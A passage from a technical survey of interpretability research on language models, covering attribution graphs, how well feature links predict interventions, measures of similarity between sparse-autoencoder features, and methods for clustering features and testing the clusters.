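Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They grouped related features by hand and found a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin". A second path ran from features for the word "capital" through features that promote the names of capitals in general. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Both initial hypotheses were therefore partly right, at least in the replacement model.

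The researchers then tested the paths in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features made the features that promote capitals less active but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

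They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the two-step path, because the shortcut from Dallas would still favour "Austin". The experiment does not show how much each path contributed to the original answer. Some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation to change the output.

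Other researchers have found the same structure in other models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovered it in Llama 3.1 8B with an automated method that uses neurons instead of features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested 100 similar prompts on Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The study used *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by two Anthropic fellows, and had a language model group the features.

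Patel and colleagues found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but the language model had failed to identify them. Suppressing the group generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made that answer more likely, including on prompts that the model had originally answered incorrectly. The two-step path is therefore not unique to the Dallas prompt, though naming capital cities is a simple task.

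### How well links predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues checked the links more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence scores in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the original model.

Part of this agreement comes from the test's design. The interventions freeze attention and hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the link. It is more informative to see whether the effect continues through further features to the output, as it did when the California features led to "Sacramento".

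Predictions get worse across more layers. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew substantially with each further layer, so a long chain of links is less reliable than any one of its links.

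When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its attribution graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph's qualitative prediction held, since the last-digit path clearly affected the last digit, but the graph was not accurate enough to predict the exact digit.

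Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The Dallas graph shows that the method can uncover an intermediate step, but not how often it would do so on arbitrary prompts.

### What the graphs leave out

Some failures come from the feature dictionary. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

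A graph of active features also omits suppressed ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A hallucinated answer may depend on this suppression, but the inactive features don't appear in the graph unless a researcher suspects their role and adds them.

Each graph also applies to only one prompt. Part of a link weight, the product of an encoder row with decoder directions, is the same on every prompt, so it could in principle give a single wiring diagram for the whole replacement model. In practice, many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in the data, and these links probably have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features were active together. The resulting links were easier to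 interpret, but the correction can hide suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

The most serious omission is why attention heads attend to particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why attention heads attended to that word. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without showing how the model selected the correct option.

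Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's attention score, the result of comparing a query with a key, depends on the activation vectors at the query's token and the key's token. Writing both vectors as sums of features splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

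$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\text{query}}\,f_j^{\text{key}}\;d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ contains the head's learned weights. A pair can contribute only if both features are active. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each link, so researchers know which heads to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important feature on the word "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed it from the key side of selected heads, roughly 3% to 10% of the total, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Steering that feature down on option B and up on another option changed the model's answer.

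This extension has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream so that each link would cross only one attention layer, but this makes links through MLPs nonlinear, and their weights may be specific to the prompt. The method also explains a head's attention score for each token separately, while the attention a token receives depends on how its score compares with those of other tokens. The number of feature pairs can become very large too. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead divides attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B among a few interpretable components.

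### When an intervention changes which features are active

Even a correct link weight can give a wrong prediction if the intervention changes which features the next layer's dictionary selects. In the earlier numerical example, ablating the Dallas feature pushed the Texas feature below its threshold. An intervention can also activate a previously inactive feature, which an ordinary attribution graph can't predict because it contains only the features that were active before the intervention.

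Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering one layer and the next. A TopK SAE keeps only the features with the $k$ highest encoder scores. Setting one active feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. A feature can enter the selection after a tiny rise in its encoder score, but its activation then jumps from zero to about the cutoff.

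Li's correction adds the predicted change to the encoder score of every feature, active or not, and then applies the TopK rule again. If the layer between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention, this predicts the new activations exactly. Li also tested whether the predicted activations could forecast the model's output, using subject-verb agreement and one pair of SAEs from Pythia-70M. The table gives the results for that pair.

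| Prediction | Median error in feature activations, relative to the true change | Average error in the change of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.237 |
| Keep the original selection | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Select again | 0.121 | 0.285 |

The new selection cut the activation error by 84%, but its error in predicting the output was almost twice that of the original selection and worse than predicting no change.

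This happens because the reconstruction error changes along with the selection. For example, an SAE might keep only one of two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the activation vector is (1.00, 0.95), the SAE selects the first feature and leaves a reconstruction error of (0, 0.95). An intervention then changes the vector slightly, to (0.94, 0.95). The SAE now selects the second feature, and the reconstruction error becomes (0.94, 0). The features change a lot, but the change in the error nearly cancels this, so the activation vector hardly moves.

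To predict the output, Li inserted the predicted features into the model but kept the old reconstruction error. In this example, selecting again correctly predicts that the second feature will be active at 0.95, but adding the old error of (0, 0.95) gives (0, 1.90), which is far from the true vector of (0.94, 0.95). Keeping the original selection wrongly predicts that the first feature will stay active at 0.94, but adding the old error gives exactly the true vector.

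The same thing happened in the real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the features that entered or left typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation vector, and the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Accurate feature predictions are therefore not enough to forecast the output through an SAE without also updating the error.

Reselection is still useful for predicting which features an intervention will switch on or off, but its advantage shrinks when researchers ablate many features together. On the Pythia-70M pair in the table, ablating all 16 active features at a token gave a median error of 0.670 with reselection and 0.631 without it. Rerunning the layer gives the exact answer and was faster than Li's method for typical numbers of interventions. For 48 interventions at one token, rerunning took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU,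 while Li's method took 10.3.

The problem mostly does not affect ReLU dictionaries. Setting one feature to zero still moved some later feature across zero in 69% of cases, but a ReLU feature's activation rises gradually from zero instead of jumping. The features that crossed zero accounted for only about 5% of the squared change, and the original selection had a median error of 0.075. JumpReLU features jump at their thresholds, and the cross-layer transcoders behind the Dallas graph use JumpReLU. Li did not test JumpReLU dictionaries, so it is unclear how much the jumps affect graphs built with them.

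## What it means for two features to be similar

Before researchers can cluster features, they have to decide what makes two features alike. Two features may push the model's activations in the same direction, be active on the same text, or change the output in the same way. A pair can be identical by one measure and unrelated by another, so the choice of measure largely determines which clusters researchers find.

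### Four measures

**Direction similarity** is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$s_{\text{dir}}(i,j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers can compute it from the sparse autoencoder's weights without running the model on any text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) prefers it to comparing activations because it takes less computation and reflects what each feature adds to the reconstruction.

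**Co-activation** is the degree to which two features are active on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define it as

$$s_{\text{act}}(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. It runs from 0, when the features are never active together, to 1, when their activations are always in the same proportion. Other versions ignore the strength of the activations. Jaccard similarity, for example, is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

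**Effect similarity** compares what happens when researchers ablate each feature. Let $e_i(x) = F(x - f_i d_i) - F(x)$ be the change in output from setting feature $i$ to zero. $F$ can be a single target output or a list of numbers, such as all the logits. Then

$$s_{\text{eff}}(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i\cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2}}$$

Effect similarity is positive if the two ablations tend to change the output in the same way and negative if they tend to change it in opposite ways. For a single target output, the linear estimate of $e_i$, the change caused by ablating feature $i$, is minus the feature's attribution score with a zero baseline. Effect similarity is therefore approximately the cosine between the two features' lists of attribution scores.

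**Description similarity** compares the written descriptions of two features. A language model writes each description after reading the text that activates the feature most. A second model converts each description into a vector, and researchers take the cosine between the two vectors.

### Pairs that are alike in only one way

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other. Even in an SAE with no reconstruction error, either can be 1 while the other is 0. Their proof uses two constructions that are easy to illustrate with numerical examples.

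Suppose there are four equally common inputs and the output is the sum of the two numbers in the activation vector. In one SAE, the activation vectors are (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). Features A and B both have direction (1, 0), but A is active on the two smaller vectors and B on the two larger ones. In another SAE, the activation vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Feature C supplies the first number and feature D the second.

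| Pair | Directions | Activations on the four inputs | Direction similarity | Co-activation | Effect similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both (1, 0) | 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C and D point in perpendicular directions, but on every input, ablating C lowers the output by the same amount as ablating D. A and B have an effect similarity of 0 because no single input has its output changed by both ablations. But each raises the output by its own activation. Effect similarity therefore misses features like these, which play the same role on different inputs.

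Pairs like A and B are probably more common in trained SAEs than pairs like C and D. An SAE could replace C and D with one feature along (1, 1) and get the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that training rewards this kind of merger but doesn't directly penalise features that share a decoder direction. Merging A and B wouldn't reduce the number of active features on any input, because only one of them is ever active at a time.

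### When the output responds linearly

The three numerical measures are related if the output responds linearly to the activation vector. Ablating feature $i$ then changes the output by $-f_i\,J d_i$, where the matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation vector into a change in the output. Substituting this into the definition of effect similarity gives Suvorikova and colleagues' main result about the measures:

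$$s_{\text{eff}}(i,j)=s_{\text{act}}(i,j)\times\cos(Jd_i,\,Jd_j)$$

A cosine is never larger than 1, so effect similarity cannot exceed co-activation in size.

For example, suppose two features have activations 2, 1, 0, 0 and 2, 0, 1, 0 on four equally common inputs. The average product is 1 and each average square is 1.25, so their co-activation is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Their decoder directions are perpendicular, but the later layers turn them into (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The effect similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

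If the output is a single number, $Jd_i$ and $Jd_j$ are single numbers, and their cosine can only be 1 or −1 (unless one of them is zero). Effect similarity then equals co-activation with a plus or minus sign. Researchers need several outputs to distinguish more finely between features' roles.

Direction similarity doesn't appear in the formula, because $J$ can change the angle between two directions. Suvorikova and colleagues show that features with almost the same direction can have opposite effects. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers use only the second number, one feature raises the output and the other lowers it. This takes an unusual network, because in this example the later layers would have to pass on the first number at less than a tenth of the strength of the second.

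In a real model, the output's sensitivity varies between inputs, so effect similarity can exceed co-activation. Suppose one feature is active on inputs 1 and 2 and another on inputs 1 and 3, always at strength 1. Their co-activation is 0.5. If the output responds to them only on input 1, and responds to both in the same way, their effect similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace co-activation in the bound with a version that weights each input by how strongly the output responds to both features on that input. The bound also needs an allowance for curvature when ablations are too large for the linear estimate.

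### Direction and activity in trained SAEs

Zhang and Wang measured how often features with similar directions are active together. They compared pairs whose direction similarity was at least 0.7 with pairs below 0.3 from the same SAEs, matched by how often the features were active. They averaged the resulting percentages across SAEs.

| Overlap in activity | Direction similarity of 0.7 or more | Direction similarity below 0.3 |
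|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of each feature's active tokens are shared | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One feature's active tokens lie mostly within the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Almost no overlap | 21.5% | 80.0% |

The left column covers all eligible pairs, and the figures were nearly the same for the subset with a match. Features with similar directions are far more likely to be active together, but fewer than a third of these pairs behaved like duplicates.

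One pair from Pythia-160M closely resembles A and B. The first feature is active on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". Their direction similarity is 0.74, but in a sample of text the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. To compare what they do, Zhang and Wang added each direction at equal strength to prompts such as "The committee's primary", using only the 18 on which neither feature was already active. Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its logit by an average of 0.56 for the first feature and 0.61 for the second. The two lists of logit changes had a cosine similarity of 0.943.

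That cosine is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because any two lists of mostly positive numbers have a fairly high cosine. Zhang and Wang also chose the word "aim" after an exploratory search. The comparison with control directions is more persuasive, because the two features raised the logit by 0.47 more on average than two unrelated features did. This is evidence that the two features share an effect on one word, but they may not share effects on the rest of the vocabulary.

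In another pair, one feature is active on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Their direction similarity is 0.76, and the two features were never active on the same token in a fresh sample. The SAE seems to have split third-person pronouns into plural and singular. To see how common such splits are, Zhang and Wang asked a language model to judge pairs that were rarely active together, without telling it which had similar directions. It consistently identified two subtypes of one category in 13.3% of the similar-direction pairs and 3.3% of the matched controls. More than half of the pairs in each group had too little evidence to judge.

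*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same 256-token block of text, and separately by how similar their directions were. The two groupings agreed more than shuffled groupings would, by 954 standard deviations. The link is certainly real, but it could still be weak, because with thousands of features even a weak link can be many standard deviations from chance. Activity in the same 256-token block also reflects the topic of a passage more than the role of a word. For example, the features for "they" and "he" would often count as occurring together, although they are never active on the same token.

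Models of cells provide a counterexample. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two models that learn from the activity of genes in single cells. Kendiukhov linked features by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two features are active together than if they were independent:

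$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A clustering algorithm then found 141 groups across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12. Many groups had a recognisable biological theme, such as cell division, immune signalling or metabolism. But the features' directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007. The average cosine within groups differed from the average between groups by only 0.075 standard deviations, so clustering by direction would probably have missed these groups.

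However, each layer of Geneformer has 4,608 features and only 6 to 12 groups, so a typical group contains hundreds of features. An average over so many pairs of features could hide small sets with similar directions. Kendiukhov also warns that sharing a group may be almost unavoidable when there are so few.

### Encoder and decoder similarity

Researchers can also compare two features by their encoder rows, which help determine when the features are active. The result can differ from a comparison of decoder directions. In the Pythia-160M example, the features for "the" and for possessives had a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21.

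Even a single feature's encoder row and decoder direction can differ noticeably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.8 between them in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The average in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B was well below the Gemma values.

Zhang and Wang attribute the mismatch to the sparsity requirement. Activation vectors cluster around a common average direction, and an encoder row close to that direction would make its feature active on nearly every token. Encoder rows are therefore almost perpendicular to it. But their measurements show that decoder directions are also almost perpendicular to the average, so this can't be the whole explanation.

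The case for using decoder similarity to find duplicates is stronger. Two features with the same encoder row are active together, so training tends to merge them, but features with duplicate decoder directions can remain separate. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, the cosine similarity between encoder rows averaged 0.43 for the features that contributed most to total activation and 0.66 for the rest. The most active features are therefore especially likely to add similar vectors in response to different inputs.

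*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the features of two SAEs twice, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most features with a close match by decoder also had a close match by encoder, but a smaller group had different partners each time.

Encoder similarity does not reliably show whether two features are active together. Features C and D could have perpendicular encoder rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and still always be active together, because every input contains both directions. Activation also depends on the selection rule. Bal points out that in a TopK SAE, a feature with a suitable decoder direction may almost never be active because other features keep outranking it.

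### Do similar features get similar descriptions?

Features with similar directions often have similar descriptions. Zhang and Wang compared direction similarity with description similarity for 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the SAEs. *Position* (2025) reports the same tendency for pairs of features from separately trained SAEs. Pairs with very similar directions often received nearly identical descriptions, while pairs with dissimilar directions usually received different ones.

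*Llama Scope* (2024) starts from a Llama 3.1 8B feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collects its nearest neighbours by direction in three SAEs. All 36 features concern wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. The paper nevertheless cautions that similarity of direction does not directly measure similarity of meaning.

Descriptions can also hide differences between features. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) compared the nearest neighbours of six features by direction and by description. The neighbours by description had almost identically worded descriptions but differed widely in the paper's measure of abstractness. The neighbours by direction were similarly abstract but did not always share a topic.

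Some features have similar descriptions only because the model that writes them uses a vague phrase, such as "common words in sentences", that could fit many unrelated features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) measures this by taking the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and calculating what share of them are also in the top 10% for description similarity. That share would be about 10% if descriptions were unrelated to directions, so a good describer should score lower.

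A feature's description is usually based on the text that activates it, so it reflects when the feature is active more than what the feature does. But features with similar descriptions aren't necessarily active together. For example, a feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she" could both be described as representing third-person pronouns, even though they respond to different words.

### Does a similar direction predict influence?

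Researchers have also used direction similarity to trace features from layer to layer, assuming that a feature gets its activity from earlier features with similar directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M.

They looked for sets of three features: a state feature in the residual stream after layer 7, an update feature in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target feature in the residual stream after layer 8. From 20 million tokens, they selected 262,735 candidate sets in which the state and update features together seemed to predict the target. They then ablated the update feature on tokens where it and the state feature were both active, and counted the effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

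The ablations had strong effects for 38,125 candidates, or 14.5%. In 88.0% of these, the target's direction similarities to the state feature and the update feature were both below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. A search based on direction similarity would therefore have missed most of the strong effects.

Candidates with high similarity were still more likely to be strong. Of the 3,211 candidates whose update and target features had a similarity of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) were strong, which is nearly five times the overall rate. However, these 2,254 made up only 6% of all the strong effects.

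Direction similarity may miss so much because it leaves out parts of the link weights used in attribution graphs. An MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream, so the update feature changes the target's encoder score by $f_u\,(e_t\cdot d_u)$, where $f_u$ and $d_u$ are the update feature's activation and decoder direction and $e_t$ is the target's encoder row. Direction similarity uses the target's decoder direction instead of $e_t$ and ignores $f_u$. A very active update feature can therefore have a large effect on the target even when $e_t\cdot d_u$ is small.

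The definition of a strong effect also affects the count. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same level, has a standard deviation of about a tenth of that level, so a change of two standard deviations is only about a fifth of that level. The same update and target features can appear in several candidates with different state features, so the 38,125 strong cases are not all separate connections.

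The result was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where both similarities were below 0.7 in 53.6% of 12,139 strong cases. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates in that model. If they had chosen the same number of candidates by the similarity between update and target, they would have included 68.2% of the strong cases, compared with 13.8% for the similarity between state and target. Direction similarity may therefore be a reasonable way to find an MLP's direct effects in some models, but a poor way to follow a feature from one layer's residual stream to the next.

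### Choosing a measure

Researchers can look for duplicates by first comparing the features' directions. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, and one matrix multiplication compares them all. Researchers can then measure co-activation for the pairs with similar directions to separate likely duplicates from pairs like A and B.

Co-activation is the natural way to find features that share a context. It finds features that respond to the same words when counted over single tokens, and features that share a topic when counted over longer blocks. The results also depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues used co-activation to compare separately trained SAEs in a very small language model, and found 2.6% more disagreement on stories about families than on stories about animals.

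Effect similarity is the most direct measure of a shared role, but it requires many ablations or a gradient estimate, and it depends on the chosen output. It also fails to detect features that play the same role in different contexts. Researchers can find those by comparing $Jd_i$ with $Jd_j$ without multiplying by co-activation, or by adding both directions to the same prompts, as Zhang and Wang did with the features for "the" and for possessives.

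## How features are clustered and what the clusters show

A similarity measure assigns a number to each pair of features. Clustering uses these numbers to group the features, and the groups depend on several choices researchers make.

### From filtering to testing

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, clustered the features of a small driving model. The model plans a car's path from a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). Their SAE had 384 features for the last internal vector before the model proposes paths. The work took seven steps:

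1. They filtered the features, dropping 125 that were active on fewer than 0.5% of 106,360 scenes and one that was active on more than half. Rare features give unreliable correlations, and a feature that is nearly always on carries little information about any particular scene.
2. They chose a similarity measure, the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two features' on/off patterns.
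3. They built a graph of the remaining 258 features, linking two features if their correlation reached a threshold.
4. They ran an algorithm called connected components, which puts two features in the same cluster if a path of links joins them.
5. They set the threshold at 0.35 and discarded groups of fewer than three features. This left four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features.
6. They labelled each cluster from the 50 scenes that activated it most. The largest cluster was for driving straight ahead slowly or standing still, and the others were for left turns, driving straight ahead fast, and right turns.
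7. They tested the clusters by changing the threshold, trying a second algorithm and comparing the clusters with the route instructions.

The four clusters contain 161 features, so more than a third of those that passed the filter belong to none of them.

### What each algorithm assumes

Clustering by connected components can group features that are not very similar. Suppose features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.3. At a threshold of 0.7, A links to B and B links to C, so all three end up in one cluster.

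Hierarchical clustering starts with every feature on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no two groups are similar enough. Its versions differ in how they compare groups. Single linkage uses the most similar pair, which gives the same clusters as connected components at the same threshold. Complete linkage uses the least similar pair. In the example, it merges B with either A or C, since both cosines are 0.8, and leaves the other feature out because the cosine between A and C is only 0.3. Average linkage compares the remaining feature with the merged pair at (0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.55, so it also leaves that feature out at a threshold of 0.7 but would add it at 0.5.

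Complete linkage is safer for finding near-duplicates because every pair in a cluster has to be similar. Chaining is useful when related features form a gradual series whose two ends have little in common.

K-means divides the features into a fixed number of clusters $K$, which the researcher chooses. It tries to minimise the total squared distance from each feature to the centre of its cluster:

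$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i\in \text{cluster } k}\|d_i-\mu_k\|^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average direction in cluster $k$. K-means works well for compact, roughly round groups of similar size. It assigns every feature to a cluster, however poorly the feature fits, and always returns $K$ clusters, even for random vectors.

Spectral clustering starts from a table of similarities $W_{ij}$ and gives each feature a coordinate $y_i$ that keeps this sum small:

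$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j)^2$$

Strongly linked features then get nearly equal coordinates. A condition on the spread of the coordinates prevents them from all being the same. The method computes several such coordinates for each feature and usually runs k-means on them. It assumes that links are strong within groups and weak between them, so it can keep a long or curved group together where ordinary k-means would split it. The researcher still has to choose the number of clusters.

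HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. It estimates the density around each feature from the distance to its nearest neighbours, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters. Features outside the dense regions are treated as noise and not assigned to a cluster.

In an informal experiment on decoder directions, HDBSCAN classified more than 90% of features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 Small, it placed at most about 35% of a layer's features in clusters. Some of those clusters were easy to recognise, including ones for compass directions, different uses of the word "side", and days of the week plus "yesterday". K-means would have put the remaining features into clusters too, without indicating that most of them were isolated. But density is hard to estimate in a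 space with hundreds of dimensions, so HDBSCAN may also reject features that do have close relatives.

### Why a map is not a clustering

Interest in feature clusters came partly from two-dimensional maps of features, which Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) made with a technique called UMAP. According to Li and colleagues, both groups noticed "neighborhoods" of related features.

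UMAP links each feature to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the features in two dimensions so that linked ones are close together. It has to distort some distances. For example, four perpendicular vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, but at most three points on a flat map can be, so some of the four will look closer together than others. The gap between two groups of points on the map therefore does not measure how different their features are.

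UMAP also doesn't assign features to groups. People group them by eye or by running a clustering algorithm on the map's coordinates, and the algorithm's clusters reflect the map's distortions. The map is still useful for browsing features and finding possible groups to test in the full space.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) call their UMAP picture "purely illustrative" and cluster the data in its original dimensions. They cluster 780,000 tokens in context rather than features. Each token has a list of numbers that estimate how every attention head in the small model Pythia-14M would respond if that token counted for more in training. They looked for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's links that lead outside it, and found 510. About half matched an SAE feature from the larger model Pythia-70M, which is some evidence that two different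 methods recover similar patterns.

### Broad regions and small families

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues grouped Gemma 2 2B's features by co-occurrence (see the previous section), applying spectral clustering to phi coefficients computed from 50,000 documents. With two clusters, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They called these clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

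The researchers set the number of clusters to two and three, so the result isn't evidence that the model has two or three lobes. The split between code and English is more robust, because a cluster for code and mathematics appeared with all five co-occurrence measures they tried.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at much smaller groups. They clustered published dictionaries by decoder direction, using spectral clustering for GPT-2 and connected components with a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral-7B. For each cluster with more than three features, they counted the dimensions needed to explain at least 80% of the variation among its directions. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. They take this as a sign that the dictionaries spread a shared low-dimensional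 structure over many features.

Some reduction is automatic, so these ratios need a baseline. Suppose a cluster has six features and every pair has the same cosine, so the cluster has no internal structure. Six points vary in at most five dimensions, and here each dimension accounts for an equal share of the variance, so four are needed to reach 80%. The ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. For other cluster sizes above three, the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 clusters are clearly flatter than this baseline, but the typical Mistral-7B cluster is only a little flatter.

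### Testing whether the clusters are real

Changing the threshold is an easy first test. Gagvani and colleagues tried three values on the driving model's features:

| Correlation threshold | Clusters | Features in each | Features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 130 |

At a correlation threshold of 0.40, the four main clusters are smaller but keep the same labels. At 0.20, chains of weak correlations join nearly all the features together. Four clusters is therefore a reasonable description of the strong correlations, but a researcher who had started at 0.20 would have reported one.

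Greedy modularity maximisation, which needs no threshold, gave similar clusters. It looks for groups whose members have more links with each other than their total number of links would predict. After its groups were matched to the original clusters, 94.3% of features had the same label under both methods. This shows the result doesn't depend on the quirks of connected components. Both methods used the same correlations, though, so their agreement can't show that co-activation was the right measure of similarity.

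A more independent test uses labels that played no part in the clustering. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to the cluster with the highest average activation, then labelled each cluster with the most common route instruction among its scenes. This recovered the correct instruction for 98.3% of scenes overall (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right). Those rates imply that roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes were labelled straight, so always answering "straight" would be right that often. The rates for turns are therefore better evidence than the overall rate that the clusters track the route.

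However, the route instruction is one of the model's inputs. Clusters that match it show that the features follow information the model received, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the model derived a distinction it was not given. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the instruction alone accounted for 26.1% of the variation in feature activations, the car's recent motion for 24.0% and the image for 14.3%. Most of the rest came from combinations of the three.

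Li and colleagues used document types as outside labels. The lobe for code and mathematics was the most active one on code and mathematics documents. This result is not fully independent of the clustering, because features that share a document type tend to be active in the same blocks, and the clustering was based on those blocks.

Random controls test whether the same procedure would find equally good clusters in meaningless data. Li and colleagues used the shuffled groupings described in the previous section as one such control. For another, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and it outperformed classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

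Shuffling is a lenient control because it destroys all structure at once. If features varied smoothly from casual to technical text without a gap, a cut in the middle would still pass both tests. Li and colleagues also used a stricter control, a random cloud of points whose spread matched that of the real features in every direction. The real features were strongly clustered compared with this cloud, particularly in the middle layers. However, their measure responds to any departure from a smooth cloud, including a ring of features with no separate groups.

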